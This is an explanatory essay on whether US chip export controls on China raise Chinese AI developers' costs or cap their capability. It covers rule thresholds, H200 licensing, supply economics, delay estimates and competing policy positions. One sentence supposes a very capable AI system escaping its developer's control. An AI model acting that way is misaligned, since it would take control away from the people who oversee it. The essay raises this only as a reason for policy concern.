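# When chip restrictions raise costs instead of limiting what frontier AI developers can build

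## What is restricted, and how chips become AI capability

Chip restrictions are government controls on who may buy, make or use the specialized processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The most far-reaching are the export controls that the United States has applied to China since October 2022. The reasoning behind them is that a developer that cannot get the chips should not be able to build the most capable AI systems, which need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. Nearly all of that compute comes from a few types of chip, designed and made by a handful of companies, most of them American or based in allied countries.

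Chip restrictions may not limit what a developer with enough money can build. It can combine more chips of an older type, buy from smugglers, rent machines in another country, or find ways to train the same model with less compute. If those options are available, the restriction works like a tax. The developer pays more, perhaps waits longer, and builds the model anyway. If they are unavailable or too limited, the restriction caps compute or capability at a level that more money cannot raise within the period in question. People who want chip controls to prevent dangerous AI systems usually have a cap in mind, so it matters a good deal whether the controls impose one or only raise costs.

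Most of the evidence comes from China, and US rules for China have changed almost every year. The latest change came in November 2026, when the US government began requiring licenses for large-scale remote access by Chinese customers, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data center over a network. Figures from before then describe a market that was easier for Chinese developers than it is now.

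### Three uses of compute

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, use compute for large training runs, experiments and inference.

Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a vast body of text or other data well. A standard rule of thumb for the arithmetic is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

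where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2023, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps 40 percent of that. Twenty thousand H100s would finish the job in about five weeks, ten thousand in ten weeks, and one thousand in nearly two years. More compute pays for a bigger model or more data, and performance improves fairly predictably with it, though each further step of the same size takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took.

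Before the large training run, researchers use smaller models to test ideas such as a new architecture, a different mix of data, or another training method. Most of the ideas fail, and nobody knows beforehand which. A team with a tenth of the compute tests fewer of them, or tests them at a scale too small to be informative. Its methods then improve more slowly, an effect that appears late and is not very visible.

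Inference means running the finished model, and it takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 400 billion operations for each token from the model above. That is tiny compared with training, but it adds up across millions of users. Developers can also get the same model to solve harder problems by using more inference on each task, letting it reason at length, try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or work for hours as an agent. Training and inference now overlap too, since much of modern training consists of letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed.

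A chip shortage need not affect training, experiments and serving customers equally. A developer can protect its flagship training run by cutting experiments or turning customers away, and an outsider who looks only at its best model will miss the effects of the shortage.

### The parts of a chip, and the units

An AI chip has a processor for arithmetic, memory that holds the data, and links to other chips. Any of these can be the bottleneck. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-center chips released up to 2025. They found that arithmetic speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. Memory size and bandwidth (the speed at which data moves from memory to the processor) took about 3.3 years or more to double, even though Nvidia switched its main data-center chips to high-bandwidth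 memory (HBM), which is stacked and placed right beside the processor.

Processors therefore spend more and more of their time waiting for data. The problem is worst in inference, because the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory and does little arithmetic with each one. Large training runs depend more on the links between chips, because thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results. Slow links leave expensive processors idle.

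US export rules compress most of this into one number, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

Here MAC is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The factor of 2 is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

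To add up chips of different kinds, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. The conversion is inexact because the result can depend on the number format used. Nvidia's B300 reaches 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is 36,000 by the first figure and 56,000 by the second, so it counts as either 2.3 or 3.5 H100s.

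| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | H100e | Place in the US rules for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 0.15 | Designed to fall below the limits; exports halted from April to July 2025 |
| A100 | 5,000 | 0.3 | Under license since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1 | Under license since October 2022 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 1 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| B300 | 56,000 | 3.5 | Presumption of denial |

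Neither unit accounts for memory or the links between chips. The H20 has a slower processor but faster memory than the H100, so it is much better for inference than its score of 0.15 suggests. The H200 counts as one H100 because it has the same arithmetic speed, even though it has more and faster memory.

### The rules from 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It usually requires exporters to get a license, and the effect depends on how officials treat the applications. An exporter should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" but has a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review."

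The first broad controls came on October 7, 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, they covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. Equipment for a factory in China needed a license if the factory made logic chips with modern, non-planar transistors at the 16- or 14-nanometer process node or below (smaller numbers mean newer generations of chip manufacturing). Similar thresholds applied to memory factories, and license applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. The equipment controls limit how many advanced chips China can make for itself.

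The 2022 rule required a license for a finished chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same processors with slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s and reworked its software to make up for the slower links.

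BIS closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which removed link speed from the test. In the version in force in January 2025, the main category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon) of at least 5.92. The density test keeps manufacturers from getting under the limit by selling the same technology as smaller chips.

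In December 2024 the controls began to cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own. Chinese buyers can generally still get HBM2, a standard about eight years old, but not HBM2e or anything newer. The rule does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, so a permitted chip can include memory that a Chinese chipmaker could not buy separately.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious chip rule, but it was never applied. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, it required a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world and added controls on the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced closed models. In countries outside the circle of US allies, it also limited buyers without pre-approved status to 50,000 chips per country, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule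 on export controls*, and some governments could double their quota by agreement with Washington. No other American chip rule has come so close to capping the quantity of compute each country could get. The rule would also have restrained the growth of data centers in third countries that rent to Chinese firms.

Exporters were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. BIS promised a replacement but had not issued one by June 2026, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) note in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding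 License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress before it could formally take effect.

This left exporters unsure what still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified that a 2023 license requirement remained in force for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they take delivery. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore needed a license to buy the chips, but it could still rent them from someone else until the November 2026 rule.

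Policy on the chips that Nvidia designs for China has been even less steady. The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H20 was then among the best Nvidia chips that a Chinese company could legally buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of an H20 and 5.16 times the TPP per dollar. Compared with the H200, the B300's advantages were 3.54 and 2.57 times. The per-dollar figures are a crude first estimate of the cost multiplier, which is how many times more a restricted developer pays for the same useful compute. They are based on release prices and theoretical peak speed, and leave out electricity, tariffs, and the extra links and engineering needed to use a larger number of weaker chips.

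The H200 became available on paper in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that they were already on sale in the United States. The conditions are strict:

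- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, among them Russia and Iran.

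The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese companies that take delivery outside China.

### The H200, and China's own limits

President Trump announced in late 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States on the way to China, so the United States charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter. For this chip, the American restriction became a literal tax with a cap on volume.

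By May 2026 the US government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But on July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

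By then the Chinese government was the tighter constraint. It wants its companies to depend less on American technology, and it runs its own import approvals. In July the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Ten such allowances would total a million chips, at least five times what Chinese officials reportedly planned to let in.

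In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to two people familiar with the matter (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 over the preceding months, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries.

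Nvidia then said on a November 17 earnings call that it was no longer shipping its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H200, to China and had left them out of its forecast. It reported $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. On November 25, Kok, Yew and Ng's *Jensen Huang is back* (2026) still described access to Nvidia chips inside China as uncertain.

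The reported figures are hard to reconcile. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion pays for about 80,000 H200s, which is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each but far short of 600,000. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or perhaps the 600,000 estimate is too high. It comes from anonymous sources, and neither Nvidia nor the Chinese ministries commented. Even so, from the summer of 2026 Chinese companies had American permission to buy many more H200s than their own government let them import.

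Chinese chip prices reflect both US controls and Chinese import policy, and nobody has separated the two effects. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Demand was also very large for weaker chips that need no special permission from Washington. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

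### What the controls are for

The stated purpose of the controls has changed over time. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said the goal was to keep sensitive technology away from China's military, intelligence and security services. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes to the Biden administration a broader strategy of cutting off high-end chips to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing as a whole, and of keeping China from making its own chips.

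The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the AI Diffusion Rule as a way to build "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI", which is the closest any of these rules came to a safety aim. When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it spoke of keeping the United States at the forefront and maintaining "global AI dominance". By January 2026 the aim was openly relative. BIS explained that the conditions on H200 sales should ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. Such a policy is compatible with a growing Chinese AI industry as long as the American one stays ahead.

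Slowing a rival and making AI safe are different aims, and a chip control can achieve one without the other. If Chinese developers build the same models a year later, or can afford to run fewer copies, the controls have helped the United States keep its lead. But people who fear that a very capable system could escape its developer's control, or help an amateur make a biological weapon, have reason to worry whoever builds it. American developers are the most likely to build one first, and the export rules don't limit them. The January 2026 rule even protects their chip supply by barring exporters from filling a Chinese order if that would delay an American one.

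## How to tell a higher price from a limit on capability

Whether a chip restriction acts as a tax or a cap depends on the supply curve, which shows how many chips sellers will provide at each price. The restriction acts as a tax if buyers can still get more chips by paying more, and as a cap if supply stops at some quantity, whatever the price.

On most real supply curves, paying more gets a buyer more chips only up to a limit. Suppose that smugglers, foreign data centers and domestic chipmakers together offer a country 50,000 H100-equivalents at twice the normal price, 90,000 at three times the normal price, and no more than 100,000 at any price. A developer that wants 20,000 can get them by paying double, while one that wants 200,000 cannot get that many. People who disagree about whether the controls limit developers may be thinking of buyers of different sizes.

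Chip restrictions can also raise costs for one developer while limiting the total supply in its country. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Because Huawei cannot expand quickly, a developer that offers it double the price will mostly take chips away from other Chinese buyers and increase China's total supply very little.

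### Price and quantity instruments

The standard economic comparison of the two kinds of control comes from Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator can reduce pollution by taxing it or by limiting the amount. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, every tax has an equivalent limit and the choice makes no difference. If it is unsure about costs, a tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity uncertain, and a limit does the reverse. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the price instrument is

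Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

where σ² is the uncertainty about marginal cost, C″ is how fast marginal cost rises, and B″, a negative number, is how fast marginal benefit falls. The quantity instrument is better when benefits curve more sharply than costs, because a small miss then does a lot of damage. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would be efficient, but too few planes might come.

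For AI, this favors a quantity limit if danger rises steeply once a developer passes a certain amount of compute, and a tax if each additional chip adds about the same risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar comparison between rules that slow a frontier developer down. A rule that fixes how the developer divides its compute makes the dates of new models predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, while a ceiling on monthly risk leaves the dates uncertain instead.

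Export controls fit the theory only loosely. Weitzman's regulator sets a price or a quantity and the producers comply. BIS refuses licenses, and smugglers, cloud companies and Chinese factories then determine both the price and the quantity, neither of which BIS knows in advance. Another difference is that, apart from the 25 percent tariff on the H200, the premium Chinese developers pay goes to the people who supply them despite the controls, and it can finance more supply. Weitzman also counts the producers' costs as a loss to the whole organization, whereas a government that wants to slow a rival may see those costs as the purpose of the controls.

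One of Weitzman's results does apply to chip restrictions. Price and quantity controls lead to almost the same output when marginal cost rises very steeply, as it does when capacity is fixed. If tripling the price of restricted chips increases their supply by only 5 percent, it makes little difference whether we call the restriction a tax or a cap.

### What a budget buys

The effect on a single developer follows from a simple relation:

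useful compute = budget × efficiency ÷ (base price × cost multiplier)

The base price is what an unrestricted developer pays for a unit of compute. Efficiency is how much the developer's methods get out of each unit, with 1 as the reference level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes the same distinction between hardware prices, which determine how many operations a budget buys, and algorithmic efficiency, which determines how good a model those operations produce. A bigger budget buys more compute only while sellers still have chips to offer. After that, only greater efficiency can raise useful compute.

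At an illustrative base price of $30,000 per H100-equivalent, $3 billion buys 100,000 of them. A cost multiplier of 2 cuts that to 50,000. A developer with $20 billion can pay $6 billion for the full cluster and spend less on other things. A developer that has only $3 billion and cannot raise more can buy only half the cluster, so the higher price limits what it can build. An investor or a government could remove that limit by providing another $3 billion, but only if there were more chips to buy.

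Doubling efficiency would also make up for the multiplier in absolute terms, but it would not close the gap to an unrestricted rival that adopts the same methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that when developers have a tenth of the leaders' compute, an efficiency gain helps them compete only to the extent that they benefit from it more than the leaders do.

A cap on a country's total compute may not constrain its best-placed developer. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, and argued that China could still supply a few high-priority training runs. The shortage would instead limit how many Chinese companies stay at the frontier, how many models they can train at once, and how widely they can deploy them. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project,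 estimated that China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2024. If China put two-thirds of those into a single national project, that project would have 10 percent of world compute, against 15 to 20 percent for the largest American one. The American project would then have at most twice the compute of the Chinese one, even though the United States as a whole would have five times as much as China.

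At the time, it was somewhat optimistic to expect central coordination of China's chip supply. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) calculated that the Huawei chips planned for 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, about 400 times the 2.4 × 10²⁵ needed for the example training run in the previous section. They still judged the supply insufficient for leading models, because dozens of developers shared it, much of it went to inference, and large Huawei clusters had historically used their chips inefficiently.

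Even a deliberate cap on total compute can leave the richest developer free to grow. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Larsen and colleagues under which countries would limit their total production of compute and robots, and sell tradable permits to the highest bidders. Any one company could still expand by outbidding the others, so a safety rule meant to stop a particular training run would also need a limit for each developer.

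### From a compute shortfall to a delay

A shortfall in compute can also be expressed as time. Suppose that the leader's compute grows g-fold each year and a follower always has k times less. The follower then has today what the leader had at some earlier date, and the delay is

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

With the illustrative values g = 3 and k = 2, the delay is 0.63 years, or about 8 months. With k = 25, it is about 2.9 years. The delay grows much more slowly than the shortfall because the frontier grows exponentially.

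| Follower's shortfall (k) | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times less | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 5 times less | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 times less | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 25 times less | 4.6 years | 2.9 years | 2.3 years |

A value of 3 or 4 for g is realistic for recent years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives four- to fivefold annual growth for the largest training runs. If frontier compute grows more slowly, the same shortfall causes a longer delay.

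Under the formula, a restriction that acts as a tax, multiplying the follower's costs by a constant k, keeps the follower a constant time behind. If the restriction acts as a cap and the follower's compute stops growing altogether, k rises g-fold every year and the delay grows by a year every year.

Budget and cost disadvantages multiply, so the delays they cause add together. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. Those companies were reportedly spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. At g = 3, the higher cost accounts for about 5 months of delay and the smaller budget for about 15. The controls may explain more than a quarter of the total delay, because companies may spend less when they cannot get the chips they want.

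The delay in model quality can differ from all of these figures. Strictly, the formula applies to a follower that learns nothing from the leader and later repeats its whole path, including experiments, with the same methods. Gan formally derives that, in this case, if compute quadruples every year, a developer that starts a year late can follow the original schedule using a quarter as large a share of its compute.

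In reality, followers copy the leader by reading papers, hiring researchers, and training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. If a follower got every new method as soon as the leader did, only its shortage of training compute would hold it back, and better methods would help it make up for that shortage sooner. The delay would be ln k ÷ ln (g × a), where a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a at about 3.5. With g = 3, the delay then falls from 8 months to between 3 and 4 months for k = 2, and from 2.9 years to 1.4 years for k = 25.

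Copying cannot take a follower past the leader, and it always takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model in which a follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts in this model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy.

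A shortage of experimental compute has the opposite effect. Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as driven by experimental compute, and find that halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. When they add human researchers to the model, the reduction is still about 45 percent. A developer that protects its flagship training run by cutting compute for everything else can therefore fall further behind than its training compute alone would indicate. Suppose it has half the leader's training compute but only a fifth of its experimental compute, and cannot copy. If the quality of its methods is proportional to its experimental compute, then at g = 3 it ends up about 13 months behind, compared with 8 months based on training compute alone.

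Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Under the simple formula with g = 3, that lag would imply a compute gap of less than twofold, far smaller than the gap between the two countries. Copying and the concentration of compute in a few projects could both explain the difference.

### Signs of a tax and signs of a cap

Nobody publishes a supply curve for restricted chips, so analysts have to infer its shape from what buyers and sellers do. Each of the usual signs has other possible causes.

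- A price premium is evidence of higher costs. It becomes evidence of a cap only if the quantity fails to rise along with the price. The right comparison is the price that unrestricted buyers pay on the same date, since Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year across the industry.
- Queues, quotas and irregular deliveries suggest that sellers cannot get more chips, because otherwise they could raise the price and serve everyone willing to pay it. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank, describes smuggled chips as arriving in small, irregular batches at large markups. The markups point to a tax and the small batches to a cap, and FDD treats both as proof that the controls work. The batches may not be so small in total: Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into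 China through 2025.
- Money that a developer wants to spend on chips and cannot is the most direct evidence of a cap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the chip bans, as AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) recounts. That fits a cap, but he did not say how many chips he could have had at double the price.
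- A developer that cancels or shrinks a training run despite having the money for it has probably hit a limit on supply. Companies rarely announce such decisions, though, and they also drop projects that were going badly.
- Trouble serving users usually appears before trouble with training. DeepSeek restricted access to its paid service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably for lack of inference compute. If it had faced only higher costs, it could have raised its prices. But no company can install thousands of chips within weeks of a surge in demand, so an unrestricted developer might have done the same. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman, which is how one would expect companies to protect their most important runs.

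A country can have spare chips while its best developers cannot get enough good ones in one place. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be unused. Many of them are in medium-sized data centers that are too unreliable to serve AI models at scale.

### Why the period matters

Over a few weeks, almost no source can supply more chips, so any restriction looks like a cap. Given several years, suppliers can build factories, open data centers in other countries and set up new smuggling routes. Weitzman makes the general point that more substitutes, including imports, become available in the long run. Large projects are slow even without restrictions. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it.

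The extra cost can also grow over time. A restricted developer keeps using old chips while its rivals buy better ones, so the cost multiplier rises with each generation. A report by the think tank CNAS estimated that using older, export-compliant chips would raise costs roughly tenfold by 2027, and predicted that developers without newer hardware would be "quickly priced out" of frontier research. The bottleneck can change too. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main problem to shift from the supply of high-bandwidth memory to the performance of each chip by 2028. A forecast that extrapolates from today's memory shortage could miss both the end of that shortage and the new limit from chip performance.

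The answer also depends on whether the goal is to deny a developer a fixed capability or a place at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, from a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. CNAS estimated that the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in cost delays a developer with a constant budget by about 20 months. The delay is longer if the developer cannot buy the newer chips that account for part of the decline. A restriction can therefore keep a developer behind the frontier for a decade but delay the model that worried the government by only a few years.

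## Three positions on what chip restrictions do

Analysts disagree about what US chip controls on China do. Some expect them to limit what Chinese developers can build, provided that the US government enforces them. Others expect them to raise costs, which determined developers will pay. Critics such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, think the controls do harm because they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and make the United States lose its influence over Chinese AI.

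Some of the most vocal companies in this debate have money at stake, though any of them may still be right. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Anthropic, an American frontier developer that campaigns against such sales, competes with Chinese developers.

### The case for a cap

McGuire gives the fullest version of this argument in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, after the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200. He argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so the American lead rests on computing power alone. The compute a country's chipmakers add each year is the number of chips they make multiplied by the performance of each, and China is short on both. Equipment controls have kept SMIC,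 its leading contract chipmaker, at the 7-nanometer process node, and other American rules stop Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made abroad. Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips by making more of them, but McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in its output by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's.

If that is right, a Chinese developer with unlimited money still cannot buy enough domestic chips, because nobody can make them in time. American cloud companies were spending about seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire thinks the Chinese companies spend less on data centers mainly because they lack chips to put in them. The large orders that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed in 2026 for graphics cards that needed no special permission from Washington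 fit this explanation.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivaled the best American ones, a month after reporting that it had trained the underlying model for $5.6 million. Technology stocks plunged, and some commentators concluded that the controls had backfired. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that DeepSeek had hardly faced working controls yet, because it had bought a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the restrictions began and trained on H800s, which the faulty first version of the rules allowed. American companies with far more chips could also use anything DeepSeek learned about saving compute to train still better models.

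RAND also rejected the idea that scarcity makes developers more inventive, arguing that if it did, start-ups with little compute would lead the field, and they don't. This is a good answer to the claim that a shortage helps a developer overall, but a weaker one to the claim that a shortage changes what a developer works on. A company short of chips has more reason to work on using them efficiently than one with plenty, and it may get ahead in that area while falling behind in others.

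Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). A ban on chips alone would work only until China had built enough chip factories of its own.

Everyone in this camp makes enforcement a condition. RAND complained that the Commerce Department realized its mistake on the H800 within a month but took a year to ban the chip. It also complained that the ban on high-bandwidth memory came five months after the press reported the plan, which gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing with Huang on December 3, 2026, by listing smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the rules. If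 advanced chips were going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The condition is reasonable, but it makes the position hard to refute, because any leak counts as a reason to enforce the rules better and never as evidence that they cannot work. For example, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote that the controls had been "highly effective" and were forcing China into "increasingly desperate illicit procurement". It cited a report that DeepSeek was training its models on smuggled Nvidia chips. A skeptic could cite the same report to show that DeepSeek got its chips anyway. The report does not settle how many chips DeepSeek wanted and could not get, which we would need to know to judge whether the procurement was desperate.

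A commentary published by the Asia Society in the spring of 2026 also says that the controls are working, but its evidence is mostly about costs and customers. It estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, and yields about a third as many usable chips. It accepts that Chinese developers have built globally competitive models with a fraction of the American compute, but argues that they can't serve those models to the whole world. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had to cap new registrations for its coding product at 20 percent of their former daily level after demand overwhelmed its servers. Controls that work this way would limit how many people can use Chinese AI, which matters for market share, but would do much less to limit what the best Chinese model can do.

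### The case for a tax and a delay

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that chips are no longer a chokepoint, though export controls treat them as a permanent one. During the Cold War, computing power depended almost entirely on hardware, so a country could withhold the capability by withholding the hardware. AI developers can now get further with the same hardware by improving algorithms, model design and how they run finished models. Chinese laboratories are therefore "adapting around hardware constraints rather than being inhibited by them". Demand for AI has also made chip smuggling lucrative. Chatham House compares it with the spyware trade, which brokers and resellers have reportedly helped expand despite export controls and bans.

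Its last argument is that much of the economic value countries are competing for may come from getting smaller models into widespread use, and those models don't need the most advanced chips. The Asia Society holds nearly the opposite view, that China's shortage hurts most in serving models to many people. The two views are partly compatible, since a small model needs less inference compute per answer. But millions of users still need a lot of compute in total, and Zhipu's overloaded servers suggest that demand outweighed the savings.

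Chip restrictions could act as a tax even if no single workaround is large, because the workarounds' effects multiply. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the compute it needs for a particular model. If smuggling and rental together double its compute, it still has only a fifth of what it needs. If better algorithms then cut the requirement 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, it can build the model in about 15 months. These gains wouldn't bring it level with a rival that uses the same algorithms and keeps adding compute. People who see restrictions as a cap are usually asking whether the developer can match such a rival, while those who see them as a tax are often asking whether it can reach a fixed target.

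Chatham House relies heavily on the example of DeepSeek, whose success it attributes to better memory management and synthetic data (training data generated by AI models) rather than the most advanced chips. But DeepSeek's H800s were not much worse than its American rivals' chips, although it had far fewer of them. Its success is good evidence that clever engineering can make up for having fewer chips, but it doesn't show much about how a developer would fare with only the much weaker chips that later rules allowed.

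Chatham House's proposed remedy is also hard to reconcile with its diagnosis. It wants governments to combine thresholds on training compute, limits on who may query advanced models and how much, and identity checks for cloud customers. This is a sensible way to raise developers' costs, because getting around all of these controls at once would take more effort and money than getting around one. But a compute threshold can restrain a developer only if that developer cannot reach the same capability with less compute.

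### The case that restrictions backfire

Huang made his argument to Congress twice in the first days of December 2026. He had resigned in November after leaks about his ties to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government was investigating for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. NVIDIA soon reinstated him, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his statement to two House committees on December 1, Huang said restrictions on American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. He compared this with 5G networks and warned against a second mistake that would "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China".

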